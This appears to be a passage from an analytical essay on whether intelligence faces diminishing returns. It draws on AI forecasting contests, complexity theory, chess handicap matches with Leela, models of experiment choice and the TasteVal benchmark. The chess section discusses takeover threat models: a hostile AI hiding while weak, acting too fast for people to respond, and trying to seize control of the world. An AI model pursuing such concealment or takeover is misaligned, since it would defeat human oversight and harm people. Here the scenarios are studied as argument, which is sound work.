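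AI systems also vary widely in quality. Metaculus enters its own bots, which combine a general-purpose model with a news search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* ranks the best-known of them 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions in the spring Cup, where Preseen's system came third. Better access to news doesn't seem to explain such differences. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots that ran the same model with different search set-ups all scored about the same.

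A third comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a likely tie on the institute's own test. The superforecasters last made predictions for that test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it fairly points out that the questions on Metaculus are all short-term. AI models that match superforecasters on questions about the next three months may not match them on questions about the next three years.

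A tie between the bots and the professionals could mean that both had reached the ceiling, or that the bots were still improving and had only just caught up. One way to tell the difference is to average the two sides' forecasts. Suppose the professionals forecast 60 per cent and the bots 40 per cent on many questions, and both turn out equally accurate. Forecasting 50 per cent each time would then give an average squared error 0.01 lower than either side's, so neither side can have been at the ceiling. If the two sides' forecasts are nearly identical, a shared ceiling is more plausible, although both might be copying the same source.

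On some ForecastBench questions the forecasters do have such a source, because they see the current price on a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. Market prices may be close to the ceiling on these questions, or some forecasters may have a small edge that the test is too short to detect.

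Professional forecasters leave room for improvement on some tasks. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared quarterly earnings predictions from the AI company Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI won 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the 50 results were independent, the AI would do this well about once in 84,000 tries. Companies' results in the same quarter are not fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

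The comparison of teams is so far barely consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and their reason for it has less support. The bots went from 20 points behind to level in about a year. If the gap stayed at zero for several more seasons while models kept improving at other things, that would be much better evidence of a ceiling than one or two seasons would be.

Forecasters who are equally accurate can still differ in capability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. AI forecasters avoid most of that cost and delay, so they can answer far more questions on the same budget. He adds that nobody has established how well they handle conditional questions, such as how the result of an election would change the chance of a stock-market crash. To plan, an agent would mostly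 need answers to questions of that kind.

### When problems get harder faster than machines get better

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a list of n items takes n² steps, a million times more computing power can handle a list a thousand times as long. If every extra item doubles the work, the same increase in power can handle only about 20 more items. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence would soon reach the same limits as everyone else.

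Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made a version of this argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. He used chess ratings on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time. For more than 30 years the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. Suppose designing better machines is like this, so that the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence:

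dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows barely faster than linearly, roughly as T log T, where T is the time elapsed. A machine with an intelligence of 1,024 would be 512 times as intelligent as one with an intelligence of 2, but would improve only ten times as fast. Felten says we can't know whether machine design works like chess, but he finds it very plausible that it does, and he thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect an explosion.

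His chess example has the same problem as Hutter's two scales. If one player is rated D points above another, then

points won / points lost = 10^(D/400)

Every 400-point gain in Elo multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so its odds grow exponentially when its rating rises linearly. For predicting who will win, the odds are at least as natural a measure as Elo, which Felten calls the natural measure of chess skill.

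In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that every step of the complexity argument is doubtful or false. According to that argument, most useful tasks are computationally hard, and hard tasks are solvable only when they are small. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, so it would earn only slightly greater rewards and have only a slightly greater effect in the long run.

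His first objection is that the theorems are usually about exact answers in the worst case, and in practice a good approximation will do. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Hard problems can therefore have nearly optimal solutions, but a superintelligence could shorten that particular route by at most 0.05 per cent. Real delivery networks may leave more room for improvement. Branwen supposes that a shipping company could still remove 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its planning, which would be a major advantage in a business where profits are only a few per cent of revenue.

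He also points out that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same steep rise in computing time as problems get larger, while one of them, with better code and specialised chips, runs thousands of times faster. He quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who observes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

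Finally, an agent can always use more computers. Branwen makes this point in reply to the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Branwen answers that the AI could get to 100 per cent by copying itself, and that Naam has assumed a fixed amount of computing. Branwen is right about the assumption, but without it the AI has to obtain the extra computers, and whether an AI that starts with few resources can do so is the question in dispute.

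Branwen uses the human brain to argue that added intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. He thinks each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, remade the planet. But people also had hands, language and thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the neurons.

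### Two discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI systems improved on the best human work on two computer science problems, by very different amounts. One was 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and theorists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method with an exponent of 1.9992. An internal model at Anthropic had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

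The number of steps falls by a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constant factors, this saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require a list of roughly 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The result matters a great deal to theorists because it disproved a limit they had assumed. It has almost no practical benefit unless someone finds a way to lower the exponent in the running time much further.

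The other discovery concerned HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, after 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

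Before these discoveries, an outsider could have taken experts' lack of progress as a sign that neither problem left much room for improvement. For HAWK, that would have been badly wrong. But two successes don't show how often AI systems search for such improvements and find nothing. The size of the saving is also a poor guide to its immediate value. An attacker with the new method would have had no target, because nobody had deployed HAWK yet and its designers withdrew it the next day.

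## Measuring what skill is worth against material: chess with a handicap

Chess players can vary skill and resources separately, whereas nobody can double a drug company's intelligence while keeping its laboratories the same. To even up a game, the stronger player can give *odds*, which means starting without some of their pieces. At queen odds, for example, they start without a queen. If the two players then score equally, the missing queen is worth as much as the difference in their skill.

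Elo ratings, in which every 400 points of lead multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, turn this into a number:

value of a handicap = normal rating gap − rating gap implied by the handicap games

Suppose two players are 800 Elo points apart, so the stronger would normally score 100 game points for each one conceded. If the stronger player starts without a knight and scores only three game points for each one conceded, the implied gap is 191 Elo points, so the knight is worth about 609 Elo points between these two players.

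### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal tried this himself in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* He put his own rating at about 1,100 and played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. (Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2,853.) Based on the ratings, he had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning with equal pieces.

At queen odds he lost only one game in ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, he won about half the time, though he describes only four games. At rook odds he lost about 20 games before his first draw and needed another 30 or so to get his first win, and at knight odds he had no chance.

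He tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, where a queen counts as nine pawns, he started with 39 points of material against 30. Equal exchanges keep the lead at nine points but shrink both totals, so once all the bishops and knights are gone, the score is 27 to 18 and his advantage has grown from 30 per cent to 50. The extra rook helped less than its nominal value suggests, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

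titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because the amateur would lose anyway. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too great, however intelligent the other side is. He added that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. He didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in such a conflict.

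By the formula above, the queen was worth about 2,830 Elo points to him. That should have looked suspicious. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated from experience how much stronger a player must be to give away a knight and still score evenly:

| Weaker player's rating | Evenly matched opponent who gives a knight | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| about 2,400 | about 3,400 | 1,000 |
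| 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 |
| 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 |
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 |

Extra material is worth less to weaker players because they are more likely to blunder it away, so skill and material complement each other, at least on this scale. But if a knight is worth 300 points to a player rated 1,100, a queen is unlikely to be worth 2,830. More likely, Stockfish played far below its rating once it had no queen.

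### Programs trained to start behind

Stockfish's developers built it for ordinary chess, in which both sides start equal and the best move is the one that survives the strongest reply. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program, originally had trouble with handicaps too. According to the project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), Leela's regular neural networks played worse the more pieces were missing. When a bishop was missing, the network seemed to play as if it were still there, overlooking the pawn weaknesses its absence created.

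Volunteers then trained networks specifically for unequal starts. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), a discussion begun by Kaufman, describes the method. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates human players, and the two never swap colours. After 100,000 to 500,000 such games, the developers have the data to train a network on the assumption that one side plays skilfully and the other plays like a human. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers, and people can play them on the website Lichess.

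The training made a large difference. The best earlier result by a program giving knight odds to grandmasters was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match at the same speed in which a specialised Leela network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

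In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three handicap matches against the chess engine Leela, which started without one of its pieces. He drew at queen odds in *bullet* chess, the fastest kind. He then lost 14–2 at knight odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*) and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

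The table also includes the main results since then. "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. A draw counts as half a point, and the last column gives the rating lead that the score implies.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time | Leela's score | Leela's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15+10 | 15–3 | 280 |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3+2 | 14–2 | 338 |
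| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 | 130 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 | 195 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 90+30 | 22–9 | 155 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 14–20 | −62 |
| Queen | Nakamura | bullet | drawn | 0 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses behind the top-50 score, along with the results of a slower event on 29 November 2025. At that event, in Jerusalem, strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one home computer. At rook odds, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

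In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent against the strong players who tried in the first 300 games, at three minutes a game with no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games before Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2,700, won the prize. A second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected that winning it would probably also take a player of Xiong's class.

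titotal would probably do badly against such a program. In late 2024, Leela at queen odds was performing at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700, depending on the speed of the game. If those are Lichess ratings, his own rating there for moderately fast games, 1,600, would give him about one point in eleven even at the bottom of that range. Against Stockfish with the same handicap he scored about nine in ten.

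So he took what one program could do without a queen as evidence of what any program could do. A strong player's failure gives only a lower limit on what skill can achieve with those pieces. His more general claim still stands. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took about nine attempts, and the winning game lasted roughly 40 minutes.

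### Reading the exchange rate

Kaufman estimates the starting value of each missing piece, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1:

| Missing piece | Kaufman's value at the start | Textbook value |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3.5 | 3 |
| Rook | 4 | 5 |
| Queen | 8 | 9 |

He thinks the textbook values apply to the endgame. A rook in its corner at the start of the game is worth only about one pawn more than a knight, which is consistent with the trouble titotal had at rook odds.

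Converting pawns into Elo is harder. The Leela Chess Zero project suggested in 2024 that one point of material is worth about 70 Elo, with a knight at 3 points and a rook at 4.6. Giving up a rook instead of a knight should then lower Leela's performance by about 112 Elo. Nakamura's matches imply a difference of 208 (338 − 130). The Jerusalem report estimates that at slow speeds Leela would score evenly against a player rated 2,600 at knight odds and 2,400 at rook odds, a difference of 200.

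These figures are rough. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games too early and might otherwise have lost the knight match only 13–3. That one point would reduce the estimate from Nakamura's matches from 208 to about 125. Other top-50 players had scored 4 per cent in 80 games at knight odds, and comparing this with the top-50 result at rook odds gives a difference of about 360. Even in chess, where the scores are exact and the pieces identical, the estimated skill needed to make up for a small amount of material varies about threefold with the players and the method. Any general rate at which intelligence makes up for resources should therefore be quoted with its source.

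### Bad moves that work

When a player starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so a program that assumes perfect replies has little reason to prefer one move to another. The best move is the one with the best expected result against the actual opponent. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman answered a forum member who had asked why Leela allowed a forced checkmate when it could have given up a rook instead. He said that losing the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the mate, which needed a brilliant sacrifice.

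*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but gains nothing extra against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper every time beats that opponent, unless they notice and switch to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, because exchanges help the side with more material. It also aims for unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish such moves.

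In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how much this matters. Leela chooses a move by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. In the standard method, it spends a growing share of its search on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Suppose a trap works unless the opponent finds one particular reply, which a person would miss 70 per cent of the time. The longer the standard search runs, the more weight it gives that reply, until Leela rates the trap as worthless and rejects it.

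Joshi's method looks at the opponent's replies only briefly, then freezes the proportions. If the correct reply has received 30 per cent of the attention by then, the program goes on assuming that the opponent will find it 30 per cent of the time, however much longer it searches. It continues to search its own moves in the normal way. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, Leela's win rates were:

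| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard method, 25 times more computing made Leela worse, because a longer search relies more on the assumption that the opponent will play well. The same extra computing raised its win rate from 58 to 82 per cent when it used Joshi's method. Switching to that method also gained Leela about 150 Elo points against people online, on the same hardware. This is an unusually clear case of a better method getting more out of the same compute.

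But Leela's improvement over older programs came partly from data, which is a resource, and not only from better choices. The networks it trained against had learned from records of human games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve further by studying each opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

### Why a longer clock helps the human

Leela's advantage depends on its opponent making mistakes, so it shrinks when the opponent has more time to avoid them. Beating Leela when it has given up its queen for a knight takes more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 2 per cent chance of a decisive error on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.98^70, or about 24 per cent. If more thinking time halves the error rate, that chance rises to about 49 per cent. Leela gains little from a slower game because it moves quickly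 however much time it has.

Kaufman estimates that tripling a top player's time, from 3+2 to about 10+5, is worth roughly 200 Elo. His own results fit this estimate. At 78, he generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but wins in slower games. When a chess programmer objected that blitz mostly proves that people make silly errors in a hurry, Kaufman replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He attributed the human losses to a mixture of tactical blunders and being gradually outplayed.

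At rook odds, Leela performed at 2,909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters but at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The tournament report estimates from this gap that a slow clock is worth about 600 Elo against Leela, more than the 500 usually estimated for ordinary chess. But the opponents also differed. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score evenly, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2,417, which reduces the gap to 492. Many of the players were also teenagers or young adults whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so the true gap may be smaller still.

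Even with an extra rook and a slow clock, people had to play almost perfectly to win. By Lichess's accuracy measure, nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with less than 97 per cent, and some players lost with over 90.

### From the board to the world

Chess leaves out much of what a more intelligent agent might do about a shortage of resources. Leela can't acquire new material except by promoting a pawn, and it can't persuade enemy pieces to change sides or invent new ones. titotal himself lists secret information, new technology and betrayal as things that would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. One reader pointed out that in many strategy games the computer gets extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and good human players still beat it. Players of such games can usually build up their forces during the game, so a better player can make up for a poor start.

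The human in a chess game also knows that a contest is under way, sees the whole board and has often practised for years. Another of titotal's readers objected that a hostile superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself while it was still weak, so people might not get to use their advantage in time. The rules of chess also guarantee the slower thinker a turn after each of the opponent's moves, whereas an AI that acted quickly could permanently leave its opponents with about as little time to think as players have in blitz chess.

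In other ways chess favors the machine unusually strongly. The rules are complete and never change, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans, and losing a game did no harm. An AI planning to take control of the world couldn't practice in such an accurate simulation, and might not survive its first failure. Its opponents would probably have computers too. Kaufman refuses the prize to anyone he suspects of using a chess program. A player with an extra queen who could consult Stockfish would win easily.

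The sizes of the handicaps matter most for the argument about rapid dominance. On the textbook scale, Leela at queen odds has 77 per cent of its opponent's material. Without its bishops and knights it has 69 per cent, and a near-beginner has beaten it with that handicap. A new AI system might start with a thousandth of the rest of the world's resources, or much less. In chess, a deficit anywhere near that size would leave a bare king, which can't win against anyone. We can also infer almost nothing about an economy in which the smaller side can trade, recruit and grow from exchange rates between skill and material measured in chess at 69 to 100 per cent of the opponent's material.

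## Measuring how far better experiments stretch fixed computing power

A chess program can evaluate a move by simulating the moves that could follow, but finding out whether a drug shrinks a tumour, or whether different training data would improve an AI model, usually requires a test that uses time, equipment and computing power. Much of a researcher's skill is choosing which tests to run. If a more intelligent researcher can get the same result from half as many tests, the benefit is as large as adding a second laboratory.

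### A bound on the gain from choosing well

A simple model of this comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses. A share r of them are productive, which means that testing one would lead to an improvement. The agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random, which succeeds with probability r. So for any one test,

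chance of success = b + (1 − b)r

An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p tests per success on average. If every test takes equally long, the speedup of one agent over another is the ratio of their chances:

speedup = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

The table compares an agent with b = 0.9 to one with b = 0.1.

| Productive share r | Chance at b = 0.9 | Chance at b = 0.1 | Speedup |
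|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.9001 | 0.1009 | 8.9 |

When every hypothesis is productive, choosing well gives no advantage. As productive hypotheses become rarer, lucky picks stop helping either agent and the speedup approaches its upper bound of b₁/b₂, which is 9 here. Multiplying out the fractions reduces "speedup ≤ b₁/b₂" to b₂(1 − b₁) ≤ b₁(1 − b₂), which holds whenever b₁ ≥ b₂.

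Luuk also simulated agents that work through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they can test only after confirming others. Most runs also included dead-end hypotheses. Luuk measured how long each agent took to make every discovery available to it, usually about ten, and averaged the times over 100 runs.

| Simulated situation | Time at b = 0.1 | Time at b = 0.9 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
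| Most facts known, 3 duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Few facts known, 9 duds per real hypothesis, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with 10 key tests 20 times slower | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Few facts known, 9 duds per real hypothesis, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with 10 key tests 5 times slower | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Adding duds raised the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5, but mostly because the less intelligent agent wasted more time. The more intelligent agent's time hardly changed. A large speedup therefore doesn't mean that progress will be fast. Slow tests take 100 units each instead of 1, and even an agent with b = 1, which always picks the best hypothesis available, needed 902 units with slow tests and 9.4 with fast ones. If a unit is a day, that is two and a half years instead of nine days. The rows with ten slower tests, which represent steps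 that need somebody's permission, show Amdahl's law again. Where the other tests are fast, these ten multiply the more intelligent agent's time by almost five and the other agent's by only 1.6, because the more intelligent agent was wasting so little time to begin with. Where the other tests are slow too, they roughly double the more intelligent agent's time.

### What the model leaves out

The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines b. When productive hypotheses are rare, b is almost exactly the agent's success rate, so the ceiling does little more than restate the assumption that one agent succeeds nine times as often as the other. Luuk chose 0.1 and 0.9 as illustrations, and nobody has measured b for people.

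A human team's success rate can be observed, and it limits how much better choice of tests could speed up the work. No agent can succeed in more than 100 per cent of its tests, so if the team succeeds in a share q of its tests, perfect choice from the same list makes the work at most 1/q times as fast. That limit is five times as fast for a team that succeeds in one test in five, and a thousand times for a team that succeeds in one in a thousand. Better choice can therefore add most in fields where people nearly always fail.

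This still assumes that both agents have the same list and run the same tests. In Luuk's model, intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests next. The agent can't invent a quicker test, learn about several hypotheses from one experiment, run experiments side by side or use a failure to judge what to try next. Luuk calls the fixed length of a test the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by arguing that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to check with slow tests.

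That is true, but the agent has to do the check only once. Suppose nine tests of 100 days each remain, and the agent already chooses its tests perfectly. If it spends 200 days developing and checking a test that takes ten days, it finishes after 290 days instead of 900. Luuk concedes that better instruments could have this effect and that the simulation doesn't capture it.

Luuk's treatment of information is less convincing. Each simulated test gives a yes or no about one hypothesis, and Luuk argues that richer results would save only a constant factor that the bound already includes. But suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds works, and a laboratory can test mixtures. Testing the compounds one at a time in random order takes about 512 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining compounds together each time takes ten. An agent with perfect foresight would need only one test, so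 ten doesn't break the bound. But the laboratory cut the number from 512 to ten without any prior idea which compound worked, and the saving grows with the number of compounds.

Running tests in parallel mostly helps whoever has more resources. Luuk answers that parallel testing produces more results but no single result sooner, and that later experiments often depend on earlier ones. When experiments don't depend on each other, the table shows roughly how many extra laboratories offset better choices of experiment. At r = 0.1, the agent with b = 0.9 succeeds 4.8 times as often per test, so a rival with b = 0.1 and five times as many laboratories makes slightly more discoveries. An agent that starts with a thousandth of everyone else's laboratories can't make up the difference by choosing better from the same list of experiments. It would have to find tests that need far fewer resources,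 or do without most tests.

### How much an agent can infer without testing

Some writers expect a superintelligence to do without most tests. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even from reasoning alone. The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and after a month and a half people have recorded about 4.2 million bits. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives. By the time a third follows, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

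Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that evidence has a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty well-chosen bits, each halving the possibilities, can single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and a photograph holds millions of bits. So this limit is far above what people manage.

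titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish with an extra queen, is a computational physicist, and he replied that nearly all the bits in such a picture are about the wrong things. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. By his estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times harder. In a video, two apples fall side by side without moving together, which looks like evidence *against* mutual attraction to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind to measure the attraction. The evidence for Einstein over Newton came from centuries of observations of Mercury and from photographs of a solar eclipse.

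titotal had also shown his readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited them to look for relativity. Both turned out to be computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps below Newton's theory, while titotal mostly shows that the frames couldn't confirm it. Very good inference can remove hypotheses that existing data contradict and move better ones to the top, but it can't choose between theories that make the same predictions about everything recorded so far. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Benthall (2017) also uses a Bayesian model in *Don't Fear the Reaper* to argue that an agent can improve its predictions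 only so far by modifying itself.

titotal grants that a real AI would have far more to go on than a few frames. It would have much of published science, and nobody knows how many open questions those data could already settle.

### Fewer experiments in physical laboratories

Materials scientists and chemists have measured what better choice of experiments is worth. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses each experiment in the light of earlier results, and automated equipment carries it out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies. They use two measures:

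acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs for a given result / experiments the software needs

enhancement factor = software's best result after n experiments / reference method's best result after n experiments

The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. Software tended to save more experiments when it had more conditions to adjust, such as temperature and the proportions of ingredients. Most studies made the comparison by replaying the search on records of old experiments, and ran few or no new ones.

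However, the usual baseline was choosing experiments at random, which scientists don't do. Comparisons with people are rarer. In a simple search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder search, for the conditions that gave the highest yield from a chemical reaction, 50 expert chemists competed with the software. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the software had overtaken their average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

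A method can reach a result much sooner without ending up with a much better one. In one laboratory's search for tough structures, software needed 18 times fewer experiments than testing a systematic grid of designs, but its enhancement factor was only about 1.2. The enhancement factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by a typical one, so it stays low wherever typical designs are already decent. Adesiji and colleagues found that it usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable condition and then declined, because even random picking finds good results eventually.

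### TasteVal

In AI research, computing power for experiments is often the scarce input. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much further AI models can stretch it than human experts can. They wrote eight research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. In a similar task that they discarded, the researcher has a pool of about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model on, and tries to make that model predict good text as accurately as possible.

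Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model under test reads the task, describes an experiment in words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and can last at most 120 hours in total. They tested 20 models released since 2023, with six attempts per task.

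Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, directing the same coding agent. Many had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

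The *compute multiplier* is the experimental compute the best expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute another researcher needs to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead uses all 40 hours and ends at a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The other measure compares final scores, regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately poor solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

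| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best experts. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The interval for GPT-6 Astra includes 1, so it may have no advantage. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

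The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

### Why speed and final scores grow at different rates

The trends can differ because extra compute has diminishing returns within a project. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the compute doubles, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is twice as efficient throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. After the same 40 hours, a model four times as efficient reaches 1.2, and one eight times as efficient reaches 1.3. Each doubling of the multiplier adds only 0.1 to the final score.

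The measured values roughly follow this pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose by about 60 per cent. A ceiling on task scores is a less likely explanation for the smaller rise, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. Growth in final scores may also have sped up slightly without the test detecting it (p = 0.12 for a change in trend).

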